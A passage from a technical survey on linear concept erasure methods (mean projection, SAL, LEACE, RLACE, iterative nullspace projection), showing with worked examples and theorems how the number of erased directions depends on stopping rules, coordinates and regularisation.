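The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear scores can remain informative under AUROC even when the group means are equal. Suppose half the inputs are "no", and their coordinate is always 0. For the "yes" inputs, the coordinate is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. Both means are 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate a coefficient of zero. But the rule "yes if below −0.5" is right for 83% of the inputs, and ranking lower values as more likely "yes" gives an AUROC of 0.67. The label is therefore already hidden by the convex criterion, with a guarding rank of 0, although hiding it by the accuracy criterion still requires removing the coordinate.

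### Mean projection, SAL, LEACE and RLACE

Mean projection is the simplest method. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) remove the mean-difference direction from every input, which makes the two class averages coincide. For K classes, they use K − 1 difference vectors.

A few outliers can pull an average away from most of its class, and the method may then leave many inputs easy to classify. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version that uses Tukey medians, points that lie as deep inside each class as possible from every side. They prove a lower bound on the number of errors any linear classifier must make afterwards, which guarantees something about accuracy rather than a convex loss. But they recommend the plain means in practice, because exact Tukey medians take too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions.

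Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, apply a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance table. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), finds pairs of directions, one for the representation and one for the label, and ranks the pairs by how strongly the projections covary. SAL then removes the top k directions from the representation. The rank of the table is the upper limit for k, and Shao and colleagues choose k by comparing the singular values. Jin and colleagues note that for a yes-or-no label written as a single number, the only direction in the table is the mean difference.

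One of SAL's results seems to contradict the proof above. Shao and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words in GloVe, a set of word embeddings. Its accuracy stayed at 100% after SAL removed one direction and fell to 50.2% after SAL removed two. This is probably because the data were not centred. SAL's formula multiplies representations by labels and assumes that both have mean zero. If the label has one column per gender and the embeddings keep their overall mean, the two columns of the resulting table are proportional to the two class means. The first direction SAL removes may then be roughly the average of all the words, which is unrelated to gender, and the second would be the difference between the class means.

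LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) hides the label while changing the representation as little as possible. It takes four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean.
2. Whiten the data, that is, change coordinates so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Remove the columns of the whitened cross-covariance table by orthogonal projection.
4. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

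For a yes-or-no label, write c for Cov(X, Y) and w for the unpenalised least-squares probe, which is Cov(X)⁻¹c. The four steps then reduce to

$$x' = x - \frac{(x-\mu)\,w}{c^\top w}\;c^\top$$

LEACE measures the concept with the probe w and subtracts it along the mean-difference direction c. These directions generally differ, so the projection is generally oblique rather than orthogonal.

In the earlier example with coordinates (S + N, N), let the label be the sign of S. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so mean projection sets that coordinate to zero and leaves (0, N). The probe is proportional to (1, −1), which isolates S, so LEACE subtracts S from the first coordinate and leaves (N, N). Both edits have rank 1 and remove every trace of the label. But the average squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE, because mean projection also deletes the N in the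 first coordinate. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE's change is the smallest possible under every norm that comes from an inner product, including ordinary length.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced RLACE, which optimises a different quantity, the loss of an opposing linear predictor. The researcher first fixes the rank k of the subspace to remove. Training then alternates between gradient steps on the predictor, which lower its loss on the projected data, and gradient steps on the projection, which raise that loss. Because projections of a fixed rank do not form a convex set, RLACE searches the smallest convex set that contains them (the Fantope) and converts the result into a true projection at the end.

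The theorem about class means determines the perfect outcome of this game for a yes-or-no label, the logistic loss and k = 1. The predictor does no better than a constant only if the class means coincide, and an orthogonal projection that removes a single direction makes them coincide only if that direction is the mean difference. A perfectly trained RLACE would therefore return the mean projection. The researcher chooses k, the number of directions RLACE removes, so RLACE can measure a guarding rank only if the researcher tries several values of k and finds the smallest one that works.

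### One projection against thirty-five

Before these methods, the usual tool was iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the erasure over several rounds. One round is rarely enough, because an orthogonal projection along the classifier's direction w equalises the class means only if w is parallel to their difference.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared it with mean projection on GloVe embeddings of the 150,000 most common words. The masculine class held the 7,500 words closest to the vector "he" minus "she", the feminine class held the 7,500 closest to its opposite, and a third class held 7,500 neutral words. They followed the original experiment, which ran 35 rounds with support vector machines (linear classifiers that maximise the gap between classes).

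| Measure | Mean projection | Iterative projection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accuracy, two classes | 50.6% after 1 direction | 50.51% after 14 rounds |
| Linear accuracy, three classes | 34.18% after 2 directions | 34.9% after 12 rounds |
| Accuracy of a small neural network | 81.6% after 1 direction | 85.0% after 35 rounds |
| Changed neighbours of random words, out of 120 | 8 | 43 |
| Changed neighbours of given names, out of 66 | 24 | 56 |
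| Correlation with human similarity ratings (0.373 before) | 0.385 | 0.489 |

A researcher who treated the number of removals as the concept's dimension could report 1, 14 or 35 for the same concept in the same embeddings. The 14 rounds are more striking because Haghighatkhah and colleagues assigned gender by closeness to a single vector, so their choice of words should have made a single direction easy to find.

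Iterative projection scored better on word similarity than the single projection, but most of that gain comes from having fewer dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions. Over 500 runs the correlation averaged 0.478, and the 0.489 from iterative projection fell within the 95% range. Thirty-five random projections alone reached 0.447. The extra rounds of iterative projection also do not seem to have removed traces of gender that the single projection missed, since the neural network recovered gender slightly better after the 35 rounds than after the single projection.

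Results were less one-sided on a practical task, predicting a person's occupation from a biography. The measure was the gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions. With word counts as input, mean projection cut this gap by 99.4% and 100 rounds of iterative projection cut it by 35%. With BERT, an early language model, mean projection cut it by 52.2% and 300 rounds of iterative projection cut it by 64.3%. Mean projection used a separate direction for each of the 28 occupations here, so these results do not compare one direction with 300. The gap also depends on much more than whether a linear probe can find gender.

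### Stronger criteria and higher ranks

The small neural network that still recovered gender 81.6% of the time could use information beyond the class means. Jin and colleagues distinguish several degrees to which a label can be hidden: the class means in a sample coincide, one particular trained classifier fails, every affine classifier fails, or the edited representation is statistically independent of the label. The rank can differ depending on which of these is required.

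Suppose two equally common classes have the same mean, and the coordinates are independent and normal within each class. Five coordinates have variance 1 in class A and 4 in class B, and the other coordinates have the same distribution in both. The cross-covariance table is zero, so the guarding rank against linear predictors is 0. But a classifier that adds up the squared deviations from the mean along the five coordinates, and predicts B when the sum is above 9.24, is right about 85% of the time.

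Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the theorem about means to such classifiers. A representation hides the label from all polynomial predictors of degree N, under the same kind of losses, exactly when the classes agree in all moments up to order N. For quadratic predictors, this means equal means and equal covariances. In the example, the covariances of the two classes differ by a matrix D with 3 in five diagonal places and 0 elsewhere. An edit T must satisfy

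$$T^\top D\,T = 0$$

Because D has no negative diagonal entries, this forces DT = 0. Then D(I − T) = D, so I − T has rank at least 5. Removing the five coordinates achieves this minimum. The guarding rank is 0 against linear predictors and 5 against quadratic ones, and the sufficient dimension here is also 5.

Even making the representation fully independent of the label can require removing fewer directions than the sufficient dimension. In an earlier example, the label was the sign of S₁ × S₂. Reading it takes both directions, so the sufficient dimension is 2. The class means coincide, so the guarding rank against linear predictors is 0. Removing S₁ alone is enough for full independence, because S₁ was equally likely to have either sign, so S₂ by itself carries no information about the label.

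Real quadratic erasure is difficult. Quirke and Belrose derived QLEACE, which moves every class to a common mean and covariance with the smallest possible change. It must transform each class differently, so it needs each input's label, and the transformations can leave new traces of that label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, modern convolutional networks learned to use these traces and did better on the edited images than on the originals. QLEACE has no guarding rank in the sense used here, because it is not one linear edit for all inputs.

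Quirke and Belrose also tested a version that applies the same edit to every input. After LEACE, it finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average, removes the direction where that difference is greatest, recomputes the covariances and repeats. The procedure cannot add information about the label, but it leaves some quadratic information, and the researcher must choose how many directions to remove. They conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable.

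Some recent methods go beyond quadratic information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE, then learns a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes as similar as possible. The result is still a linear edit, so its rank can be compared with a guarding rank. The researcher chooses that rank to balance how much of the concept is removed against how much other information is kept.

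*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) first applies two linear edits: LEACE, to remove differences in the means, and a rank-2 projection, to remove the largest differences in covariance. For a yes-or-no concept, these affect at most three directions, out of 768 to 5,376 in the paper's tests. The method then trains a small neural network to detect what remains of the concept, and moves each input a small step in its own direction to reduce what the network finds. It retrains the network every eight rounds, because a new one can find traces that the last one missed. Because the directions differ between inputs, no single subspace accounts for the whole edit, so the method doesn't give a rank for the concept.

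Kernel methods avoid this by mapping each input to a longer list of features, such as all squares and products of its coordinates, and removing directions in that larger space. Shao and colleagues built a version of SAL this way, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) does the same for the adversarial game, with k = 1. The proof about ranks also applies to the new features, so one direction is again enough for a yes-or-no label. In the example with five unequal variances, the feature means of the two classes differ along a single direction, the sum of the five squares. For the same data and label, the guarding rank is thus 0 for linear predictors. For quadratic predictors, it is 5 when the edit acts on the representation and 1 when it acts on the quadratic features.

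## Counting directions by repeated erasure

The usual way to count directions is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which *Null It Out* introduced. The researcher supplies a set of representations with labels and a number of rounds, n. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the current representations.
2. Compute the orthogonal projection onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of points where all its weighted sums are zero.
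3. Apply this projection to every representation and pass the results to the next round.

For a yes-or-no label, the classifier has one coefficient vector w, and a round replaces each representation x with

$$x' = x - \frac{(xw)\,w^\top}{w^\top w}$$

The old classifier now gives every input the same score. A new classifier may still find something to use, so the procedure repeats.

*Null It Out* describes the loop as running until no further classifier can succeed, but in the formal algorithm the researcher chooses the number of rounds in advance. The experiments used from 35 to 300 rounds. In an appendix, *Null It Out* calls the number "somehow arbitrary" and presents it as a trade-off, since more rounds reduce the differences between groups but eventually lower accuracy on the main task.

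The paper also proves that each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. For a linear model with a convex loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of some input to w. If w starts at zero, it is therefore always a combination of the current inputs, which have no component along the directions already removed. So if training meets these conditions, n rounds on a yes-or-no label remove n separate dimensions.

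### From rounds to dimensions

INLP was designed to hide an attribute from linear classifiers, and removing more directions than necessary matters little for that goal. But *Null It Out* also concluded that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span the gender subspace of the embeddings. Part of its evidence was a comparison between ten learned directions and ten that people had picked by hand, such as "she" minus "he" and "mother" minus "father". Removing the hand-picked directions left a linear classifier 80.7% accurate, while removing the learned ones reduced its accuracy to 54.4%.

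Not all of the directions are clearly about gender. For biographies, the paper lists the words closest to each of the first fifteen directions. The first separates "his" and "he" from "herself" and "she". The fifth has 1935 and 1955 at one end and "yoga" at the other, and the tenth has 82, 91 and 92 opposite "ASP.NET", a programming framework. The paper leaves open whether such words reflect subtle differences in how people write about men and women or are just noise.

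Two years later, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, by largely the same team, withdrew the conclusion. On BERT's representations of the biographies, a linear classifier identified gender with 99.3% accuracy. One round of INLP lowered this only to 99.0%, and 100 rounds lowered it to 53.2%, about what one gets by always guessing the more common gender. But removing a single direction found by the adversarial method lowered it to 52.5%. The earlier paper correctly observed that many orthogonal directions can each predict gender, but it doesn't follow that hiding gender requires removing all of them.

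Others have since used the number of rounds as a measurement. Joseph and colleagues define the "effective dimensionality" of a physical variable as K, the number of probes they can train before performance approaches chance. For a ball's heading, where each probe has a sine and a cosine output, they report 2K. Neuroscientists use a similar loop, but not to count directions. *Message-Relevant Dimension Reduction of Neural Populations* (2024) uses "iterative regression", which predicts a stimulus from the activity of n neurons, removes the fitted direction and repeats for all n dimensions. Because this method produces a complete set of axes, it has no stopping rule, and the number of rounds does not measure anything about the stimulus.

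A count therefore depends on the stopping rule, and the loop will always satisfy some rule eventually. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that each round shortens every representation with a component along the direction it removes, so all representations shrink towards zero if the loop runs long enough. In a d-dimensional space, removing d directions at right angles to each other leaves nothing to classify. The same paper describes a case where the probe puts all its weight on a feature of some other task and none on the features that carry the concept. The first round then removes that feature and leaves the concept untouched, but still adds one to the count.

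The rule "stop at chance" is also unclear, because accuracy can pass through chance without settling there. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) applied INLP to whole datasets and then measured cross-validated accuracy, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Within a few rounds, accuracy was far below chance, and for word counts it fell to zero almost at once. This is probably because INLP had balanced the two classes over the whole dataset. If one class then leans slightly in some direction within the training part, it must lean the opposite way in the test part, so the classifier gets the test part wrong.

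### Three thermometers, three counts

These difficulties don't all come from noisy data or imperfect training. The three thermometers from earlier show this, because their exact covariances are known. Each reading is the temperature S plus independent noise, with noise variances of 1, 2 and 4. One direction is sufficient.

Any weights (v₁, v₂, v₃) on the readings give (v₁ + v₂ + v₃) times S, plus noise with variance v₁² + 2v₂² + 4v₃². Since S has variance 1, the R squared of the best prediction from this projection is

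$$R^2 = \frac{(v_1+v_2+v_3)^2}{(v_1+v_2+v_3)^2 + v_1^2 + 2v_2^2 + 4v_3^2}$$

Fitting by least squares, removing the fitted direction and refitting gives three rounds:

| Round | Direction fitted and removed | Multiple of S | Noise variance | R squared before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 1) | 7 | 28 | 0.636 |
| 2 | (−22, 31, 26) | 35 | 5,110 | 0.193 |
| 3 | (1, −6, 8) | 3 | 329 | 0.027 |

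Suppose three researchers have the same thermometers and make no estimation error. The one who stops erasing when R squared falls below 0.3 counts one direction, the one who uses a threshold of 0.1 counts two, and the one who uses 0.01 counts three.

The second probe succeeds because the first removal leaves some of the temperature, S, in the readings. Before the removal, S enters the three readings equally, as (1, 1, 1). The first probe's weights are (4, 2, 1), with the largest on the best thermometer, and the projection subtracts from the readings in those proportions. This leaves S in the readings in the proportions (−1/3, 1/3, 2/3), because the projection subtracts too much from the first reading and too little from the other two.

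The first probe already reached an R squared of 0.636, the best that all three readings can do together, so the second probe's R squared of 0.193 does not represent new information. Perpendicular directions can carry much of the same information. The first two directions are at right angles, but the original readings' projections onto them have a correlation of 0.55.

If the three noise variances were equal, the probe's weights would be (1, 1, 1), the same proportions in which S enters the readings. One removal would then remove S completely, and the count would be 1 at every threshold. Changing the units of the original thermometers, by dividing the second reading by √2 and the third by 2, has the same effect. All three readings then have the same noise variance, and the fitted direction matches the proportions in which S enters them. The next table compares this rescaling with standardising,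 a common preprocessing step that scales every coordinate to variance 1.

| Units of the readings | R squared in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Count at 0.3 | Count at 0.1 | Count at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.636, 0.193, 0.027 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each reading has variance 1 | 0.636, 0.047, 0.0005 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each noise has variance 1 | 0.636, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row contains the same information about the temperature. The first probe does equally well in all of them, and the results differ only in the later rounds.

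### A rule for the exact count

A general rule explains these results for any label that is a single number. The exact count is the number of rounds before a least-squares probe finds no linear relation at all. V denotes Cov(X), which must have an inverse, and c denotes Cov(X, Y).

The eigenvectors of V are the directions that V stretches without turning, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of X along it. Eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue form an eigenspace, and the vector c splits into one part for each eigenspace. The exact count is the number of these parts that are nonzero.

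To derive this, suppose the loop has removed k directions, which span a subspace U. The next probe chooses w at right angles to U so as to minimise the expected squared error. Half the slope of this error is Vw − c. At the minimum, the slope has no component in any direction that w may move, so Vw − c must lie in U. For some u in U, then,

$$Vw = c - u, \qquad w = V^{-1}c - V^{-1}u$$

In the first round, U contains only zero, so w is V⁻¹c, the ordinary least-squares solution. In the second, u is a multiple of V⁻¹c, so w combines V⁻¹c with V⁻²c. Each further round brings in one more power of V⁻¹. Because every nonzero w is at right angles to the earlier ones, it also adds a dimension. The first k erased directions therefore span the same subspace as

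$$V^{-1}c,\; V^{-2}c,\; \dots,\; V^{-k}c$$

The loop ends when w = 0, and this happens exactly when c itself lies in U. There must then be numbers a₁, …, a_k for which

$$c = a_1V^{-1}c + a_2V^{-2}c + \dots + a_kV^{-k}c$$

Within an eigenspace with eigenvalue λ, multiplying by V⁻¹ is the same as multiplying by t = 1/λ. The condition therefore becomes

$$1 = a_1t + a_2t^2 + \dots + a_kt^k$$

for every eigenvalue where c has a nonzero part. Suppose there are m of these. A polynomial equation of degree k has at most k solutions, so k must be at least m. When k equals m, suitable numbers exist, because the product (1 − λ₁t)(1 − λ₂t)…(1 − λ_mt) is zero at all m values of t and has constant term 1. The loop therefore ends after exactly m rounds.

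For the thermometers, the eigenvalues of V are about 1.34, 2.79 and 5.87, and c = (1, 1, 1) has weight on all three eigenvectors, so the exact count is 3. If all noise variances were 1, the eigenvalues would be 1, 1 and 4, and c would lie entirely in the eigenspace of 4, so the count would be 1. In general, the exact count for a set of thermometers is the number of different noise levels. A hundred thermometers, each slightly noisier than the last, would give a count of 100 even though one direction captures the temperature.

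In a real network layer with 1,024 coordinates, the eigenvalues will almost always all differ, and c will have at least a little weight on every eigenvector. The rule therefore gives an exact count of 1,024 for practically any concept that a linear probe can read. When a researcher who erases by least squares reports a smaller number, such as 40, that number comes from the cutoff she chose.

The count can also be too low. Let the two coordinates, S₁ and S₂, be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be S₁ + S₂². The probe finds S₁, and erasure removes it. S₂ has no linear relation with the label, so the count is 1, although the sufficient dimension is 2. The exact count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the sufficient dimension. It is an upper bound on the guarding rank, since removing the counted directions is enough to hide the label from linear probes.

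*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves two related results. With least-squares probes, INLP generally doesn't find the smallest set of directions to remove, because its first direction is V⁻¹c and removing c alone would suffice. With probes that look for the greatest covariance with the label instead, the same loop does find the smallest set. For a single-number label, such a probe picks c itself, so it always finishes in one round. With the thermometers, it would remove the plain average of the readings and return a count of 1, where least squares returns 3. (A large ridge penalty also pushes the least-squares direction towards c.)

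### The same concept with a count of one or two

Jin and colleagues prove that the count can change when nothing changes except the coordinates. Let S and N be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let the label be the sign of S, coded as 1 or −1. The representation is

$$X_a = (S + aN,\; N)$$

for some fixed number a. When a = 0, the two coordinates hold S and N separately, and a = 1 gives the example (S + N, N) from earlier. Going from one value of a to another is an invertible reparameterisation. The sufficient dimension and the guarding rank therefore stay at 1 for every a, since neither depends on the coordinates.

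Their first theorem states that the erasure count is 1 when a = 0 and 2 for every other value of a. The proof needs only the covariances:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1+a^2 & a \\ a & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V^{-1}c = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -a \end{pmatrix}$$

The first round removes the direction of (1, −a), and the only direction at right angles to it is that of (a, 1). Projecting the representation onto (a, 1) gives

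$$a(S+aN) + N = aS + (1+a^2)N$$

Its covariance with the label is a√(2/π). If a = 0, the covariance is zero and the loop stops after one round. Otherwise, the second probe finds a relation, and removing the remaining direction leaves nothing in the plane. The theorem also covers probes with any finite ridge penalty.

For a = 1, it is easy to follow a single point. The first removal turns (S + N, N) into

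$$(\tfrac{1}{2}S + N,\; \tfrac{1}{2}S + N)$$

Before this step, the second coordinate contained no S. It now contains half of S, because the projection subtracts along (1, −1) while S enters along (1, 0). The second direction in the count is thus a by-product of removing the first.

The work is a recent preprint, but this proof is short enough to check by hand. The eigenvalue rule gives the same result. When a = 0, V is the identity matrix and has only one eigenvalue. For any other a, V has two different eigenvalues and c is not an eigenvector, so c has weight on both.

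How much would this matter in practice? Jin and colleagues point out themselves that a jump from 1 to 2 can rest on a very small effect. With no ridge penalty, the second probe's R squared is

$$R^2 = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1+a^2)^2}$$

The first probe reaches 0.637, but the second reaches at most 0.127, at a = 1 and a = −1. If a researcher stops when a probe scores below 0.1, the count is 2 only when |a| is between about 0.57 and 1.74. One could therefore defend erasure counts by arguing that a sensible threshold excludes such weak leftover signals.

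That defence fails when a representation has many redundant coordinates. Suppose one precise thermometer has a noise variance of 0.1, and a thousand poor ones each have a noise variance of 100. The average of the thousand is as accurate as the precise one, and the best weighting of all the readings has an R squared of 0.952. The fitted direction points almost entirely along the precise thermometer, because each poor one gets very little weight. Removing that direction therefore leaves the thousand nearly intact, and the second probe still reaches 0.909. Erasure would continue under any reasonable threshold, even though the sufficient dimension is 1. Each further group of thermometers, if much larger and noisier than the last, would add roughly one more high-scoring round.

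### Probes with several outputs

A probe for an angle has two outputs, and Joseph and colleagues remove both of its directions in each round. They use a QR decomposition, which turns the columns of coefficients into perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. Jin and colleagues' second theorem covers this kind of removal. In it, S and N are now lists of r independent normal variables, the label is the whole list S, and the representation (S + aN, N) has 2r coordinates.

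When a = 0, the first round removes the r coordinates that hold S, and the loop ends. When a is not zero, the first probe still predicts S perfectly, by subtracting a times each N from the matching coordinate. Removing its r directions leaves r combinations of the form

$$aS_i + (1+a^2)N_i$$

Each of these still covaries with its own S_i, so the second probe again has r independent directions. After removing them, the loop has used up all 2r dimensions and deleted every N along with S. The sufficient dimension and the guarding rank are both r throughout. With two outputs, the loop removes two directions in one coordinate system and four in the other. The video study also has two outputs and uses the same removal step. But S is normally distributed here, whereas the sine and cosine of an angle lie on a circle, so the theorem doesn't predict what the video study should have found.

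Jin and colleagues also tested coordinates that were only mildly distorted. They took eight independent normal variables, made a label from the first and 0.7 times the second, and mixed all eight with an invertible matrix. To control how unevenly the matrix stretched the space, they fixed the ratio of its greatest to its least stretch, and they tried 50 random orientations at each of several ratios. In each round they refitted a two-output probe by least squares but removed only its strongest direction, stopping when no covariance with the label was left.

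| Greatest stretch divided by least | Count, by orthogonal projection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 in all 50 orientations |
| 10 | 8 in all 50 orientations |
| 100 | 8 in all 50 orientations |
| 1,000 | 8 in all 50 orientations |

The sufficient dimension and guarding rank are 2 in every row. When the ratio is 1, the matrix can only rotate or reflect the space, so lengths and angles stay the same. A ratio of 3 is already enough to push the count to the full number of coordinates, and more distortion cannot raise it further. Although the eigenvalue rule was derived for a single-number label, it suggests why: the uneven stretching gives the covariance matrix eight different eigenvalues. (With a different metric, based on the covariance, the count stayed at 2 in every trial.)

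These runs stopped at numerical zero, about one part in a billion. A threshold of 0.1 on R squared would presumably have ended many of them sooner. The experiment shows what count the procedure reaches without a threshold, and predicting the count at a particular threshold would require knowing the distortion.

### Rounds are not ranks

With several outputs, the number of rounds no longer equals the number of removed directions. In the second theorem, the loop takes one round or two, but the edit has rank r or 2r. Jin and colleagues therefore report both the erasure count and the cumulative edit rank, which is the rank of I − T, where T is the single matrix that has the same effect as all the rounds together.

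For a yes-or-no label, the rank equals the number of rounds if every round removes one direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. For a probe with two outputs, the rank is 2K after K rounds if each round adds two new directions. Doubling the number of rounds to get the rank relies on this assumption, but a round can add fewer than two.

A small example shows how. Suppose the first round removes the direction (1, 0) from a plane, so that each point (p, q) becomes (0, q). The next probe has coefficients (0.6, 0.8). Its first coefficient has no effect on the predictions, since every first coordinate is now zero. It may simply be left over from random starting values. But the projection uses the whole vector, so it turns (0, q) into

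$$(0,\,q) - 0.8q\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (-0.48q,\; 0.36q)$$

After two rounds, the cumulative edit rank is 2, the most that a plane allows, but a third probe can still read q perfectly. The count can keep rising after the rank has reached its limit because each new removal partly undoes an earlier one. Removing only the part of the probe at right angles to the first direction, which is (0, 1), would have left nothing.

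*Null It Out* avoids this in practice by projecting onto the intersection of all the nullspaces, which gives a proper projection even when the fitted directions aren't at right angles. The theorems of Jin and colleagues also concern loops that avoid it, but the written procedure of Joseph and colleagues applies one projection after another. When Jin and colleagues followed that procedure with trained two-output probes on a representation with four coordinates and a = 1, it ran for an average of 5.75 rounds, even with every run capped at eight. At two directions per round, that gives an average count of 11.5 directions, although the space has only four dimensions.

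## How regularisation, loss and training change the count

The counts in the thermometer example came from least squares with exact covariances and no penalty. Researchers training probes on real representations add a penalty, choose a loss, run an optimiser for a limited time and work from a finite sample. Each of these changes the direction the probe returns, and the direction removed in the first round determines what later rounds can find.

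### From least squares to the mean difference

Write V for Cov(X) and c for Cov(X, Y), as before. With a ridge penalty, the least-squares probe is

$$w_\lambda = (V + \lambda I)^{-1}c$$

Here the penalty, λ times the squared length of w, is added to the average squared error. Some software adds it to the sum of the squared errors over all n inputs instead. The effective penalty is then λ/n, so with ten times as much data, the same λ gives a penalty a tenth as strong.

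The formula is easier to read one eigenvector of V at a time. If $v_i$ is the variance of X along eigenvector i and $c_i$ is the covariance with the label along it, the probe's weight there is

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{v_i + \lambda}$$

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, use this form to explain what the penalty does. At λ = 0, the probe divides each covariance by the variance, so a direction in which the representation hardly varies can get a very large weight. When λ is much larger than every variance, all the denominators are nearly equal and w points along c. For a yes-or-no label, c is parallel to the mean-difference direction, so the probe turns from the least-squares direction to the mean difference as λ grows from zero to infinity.

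No finite λ changes the exact count. The eigenvalue rule still applies, with V + λI in place of V. Adding λ to every eigenvalue doesn't change the eigenvectors or make distinct eigenvalues equal, so c has a nonzero part in the same number of eigenspaces. The penalty also keeps each new probe orthogonal to the earlier ones, because weight on a removed direction increases the penalty without improving the prediction. In the limit of infinite λ, however, the probe removes c itself, and the count for a yes-or-no label is always 1.

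So the exact count for the three thermometers is 3 for every finite λ and 1 in the limit. The scores make this jump easier to understand. For the thermometers, the penalty changes the fitted direction just as adding λ to each noise variance would, so the weights are proportional to 1/(1 + λ), 1/(2 + λ) and 1/(4 + λ). As λ grows, the weights become more equal and the first removal leaves less information about the temperature.

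| λ | First direction removed | R squared in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Count at 0.3 | Count at 0.1 | Count at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2, 1) | 0.636, 0.193, 0.027 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | (15, 10, 6) | 0.628, 0.108, 0.009 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | (84, 77, 66) | 0.586, 0.0099, 0.00006 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jin and colleagues give a formula for the same effect in their example with coordinates (S + aN, N). After the first removal, the best remaining prediction has

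$$R^2 = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1+a^2+\lambda)^2}$$

At a = 1 this is 0.127 without a penalty (λ = 0), 0.064 at λ = 1 and 0.004 at λ = 10. With a threshold of 0.1, the count falls from 2 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1, though the sufficient dimension and the guarding rank are 1 in both cases.

These scores assume that the researcher rescales each probe's output to fit the label as well as possible. A ridge penalty also shrinks the output towards the average, which lowers the R squared of the raw predictions. For the thermometers, the first probe's raw predictions reach an R squared of 0.33 at λ = 10 and 0.06 at λ = 100. A researcher who required a raw R squared of at least 0.1 would therefore report that temperature occupies no directions at λ = 100. AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so shrinkage doesn't affect it.

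In language models, the directions at the two ends of the path can differ greatly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) followed the path for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Held-out AUROC was highest, at 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was near τ, the average variance of a coordinate within a class. It fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. So the mean difference can be a poor direction for reading a yes-or-no label, even though removing that one direction hides the label from linear probes.

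At the other end, least squares has a problem with sampling noise. Suppose a direction has no covariance with the label in the population. In a sample of n inputs it still has a small one by chance, and Emneby and colleagues show that its typical least-squares weight is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_v\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ_Y and σ_v are the standard deviations of the label and of X along that direction. The weight grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. Emneby and colleagues trained probes for people's birth years on 8,000 prompts in Llama 2 7B, whose layers have 4,096 coordinates. For 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. The variance of the representation along the least-squares direction was only 0.02, compared with 3.8 for a ridge probe with λ = 10,000 (or 1.25 per prompt). On an 80/20 split, the error of the least-squares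 probe rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28.

Emneby and colleagues did not count directions, but their result suggests that unpenalised probes on samples of this size would give very high counts, with many rounds fitting noise. The top principal component in that layer has a variance of 25,570, so removing a direction with a variance of 0.02 would leave the next probe with almost the same data.

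*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which studies chemical properties in a molecule-generating network, prefers least squares when the fitted vector will be used as a direction, because a ridge penalty may rotate the vector away from the unpenalised solution. The penalty does rotate it, but this is a drawback only if the unpenalised direction is the right one, and in Llama 2 the sampling noise makes that doubtful.

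### Weights and patterns

Why does removing the direction that reads a concept best so often leave the concept readable? Haufe and colleagues gave the general explanation in 2014, for brain recordings. The weights of a linear decoder are instructions for extracting a signal, and part of their job is to cancel noise. They don't show where in the recording the signal is. For that one needs the pattern, which is proportional to

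$$\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,w$$

For an unpenalised least-squares probe, w is V⁻¹c, so the pattern is c. In the coordinates (S + N, N), the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), because the second coordinate only cancels N.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction to neural networks. It calls the probe's weights a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. The difference of means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The paper defines a path between the two, controlled by one parameter. When the aim was to specify a concept, results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern.

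Iterative erasure fits a filter but removes it as though it were a pattern, which is why the first removal in the coordinates (S + N, N) left half of S behind. Mean projection removes the pattern instead, and it always gives a count of 1 for a yes-or-no label.

When the probe has a penalty, converting its weights to a pattern with Cov(X)w_λ no longer gives c. It scales c's component along each eigenvector of Cov(X) by $v_i/(v_i+\lambda)$, where $v_i$ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying w_λ by Cov(X) + λI recovers c.

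### The same λ in different units

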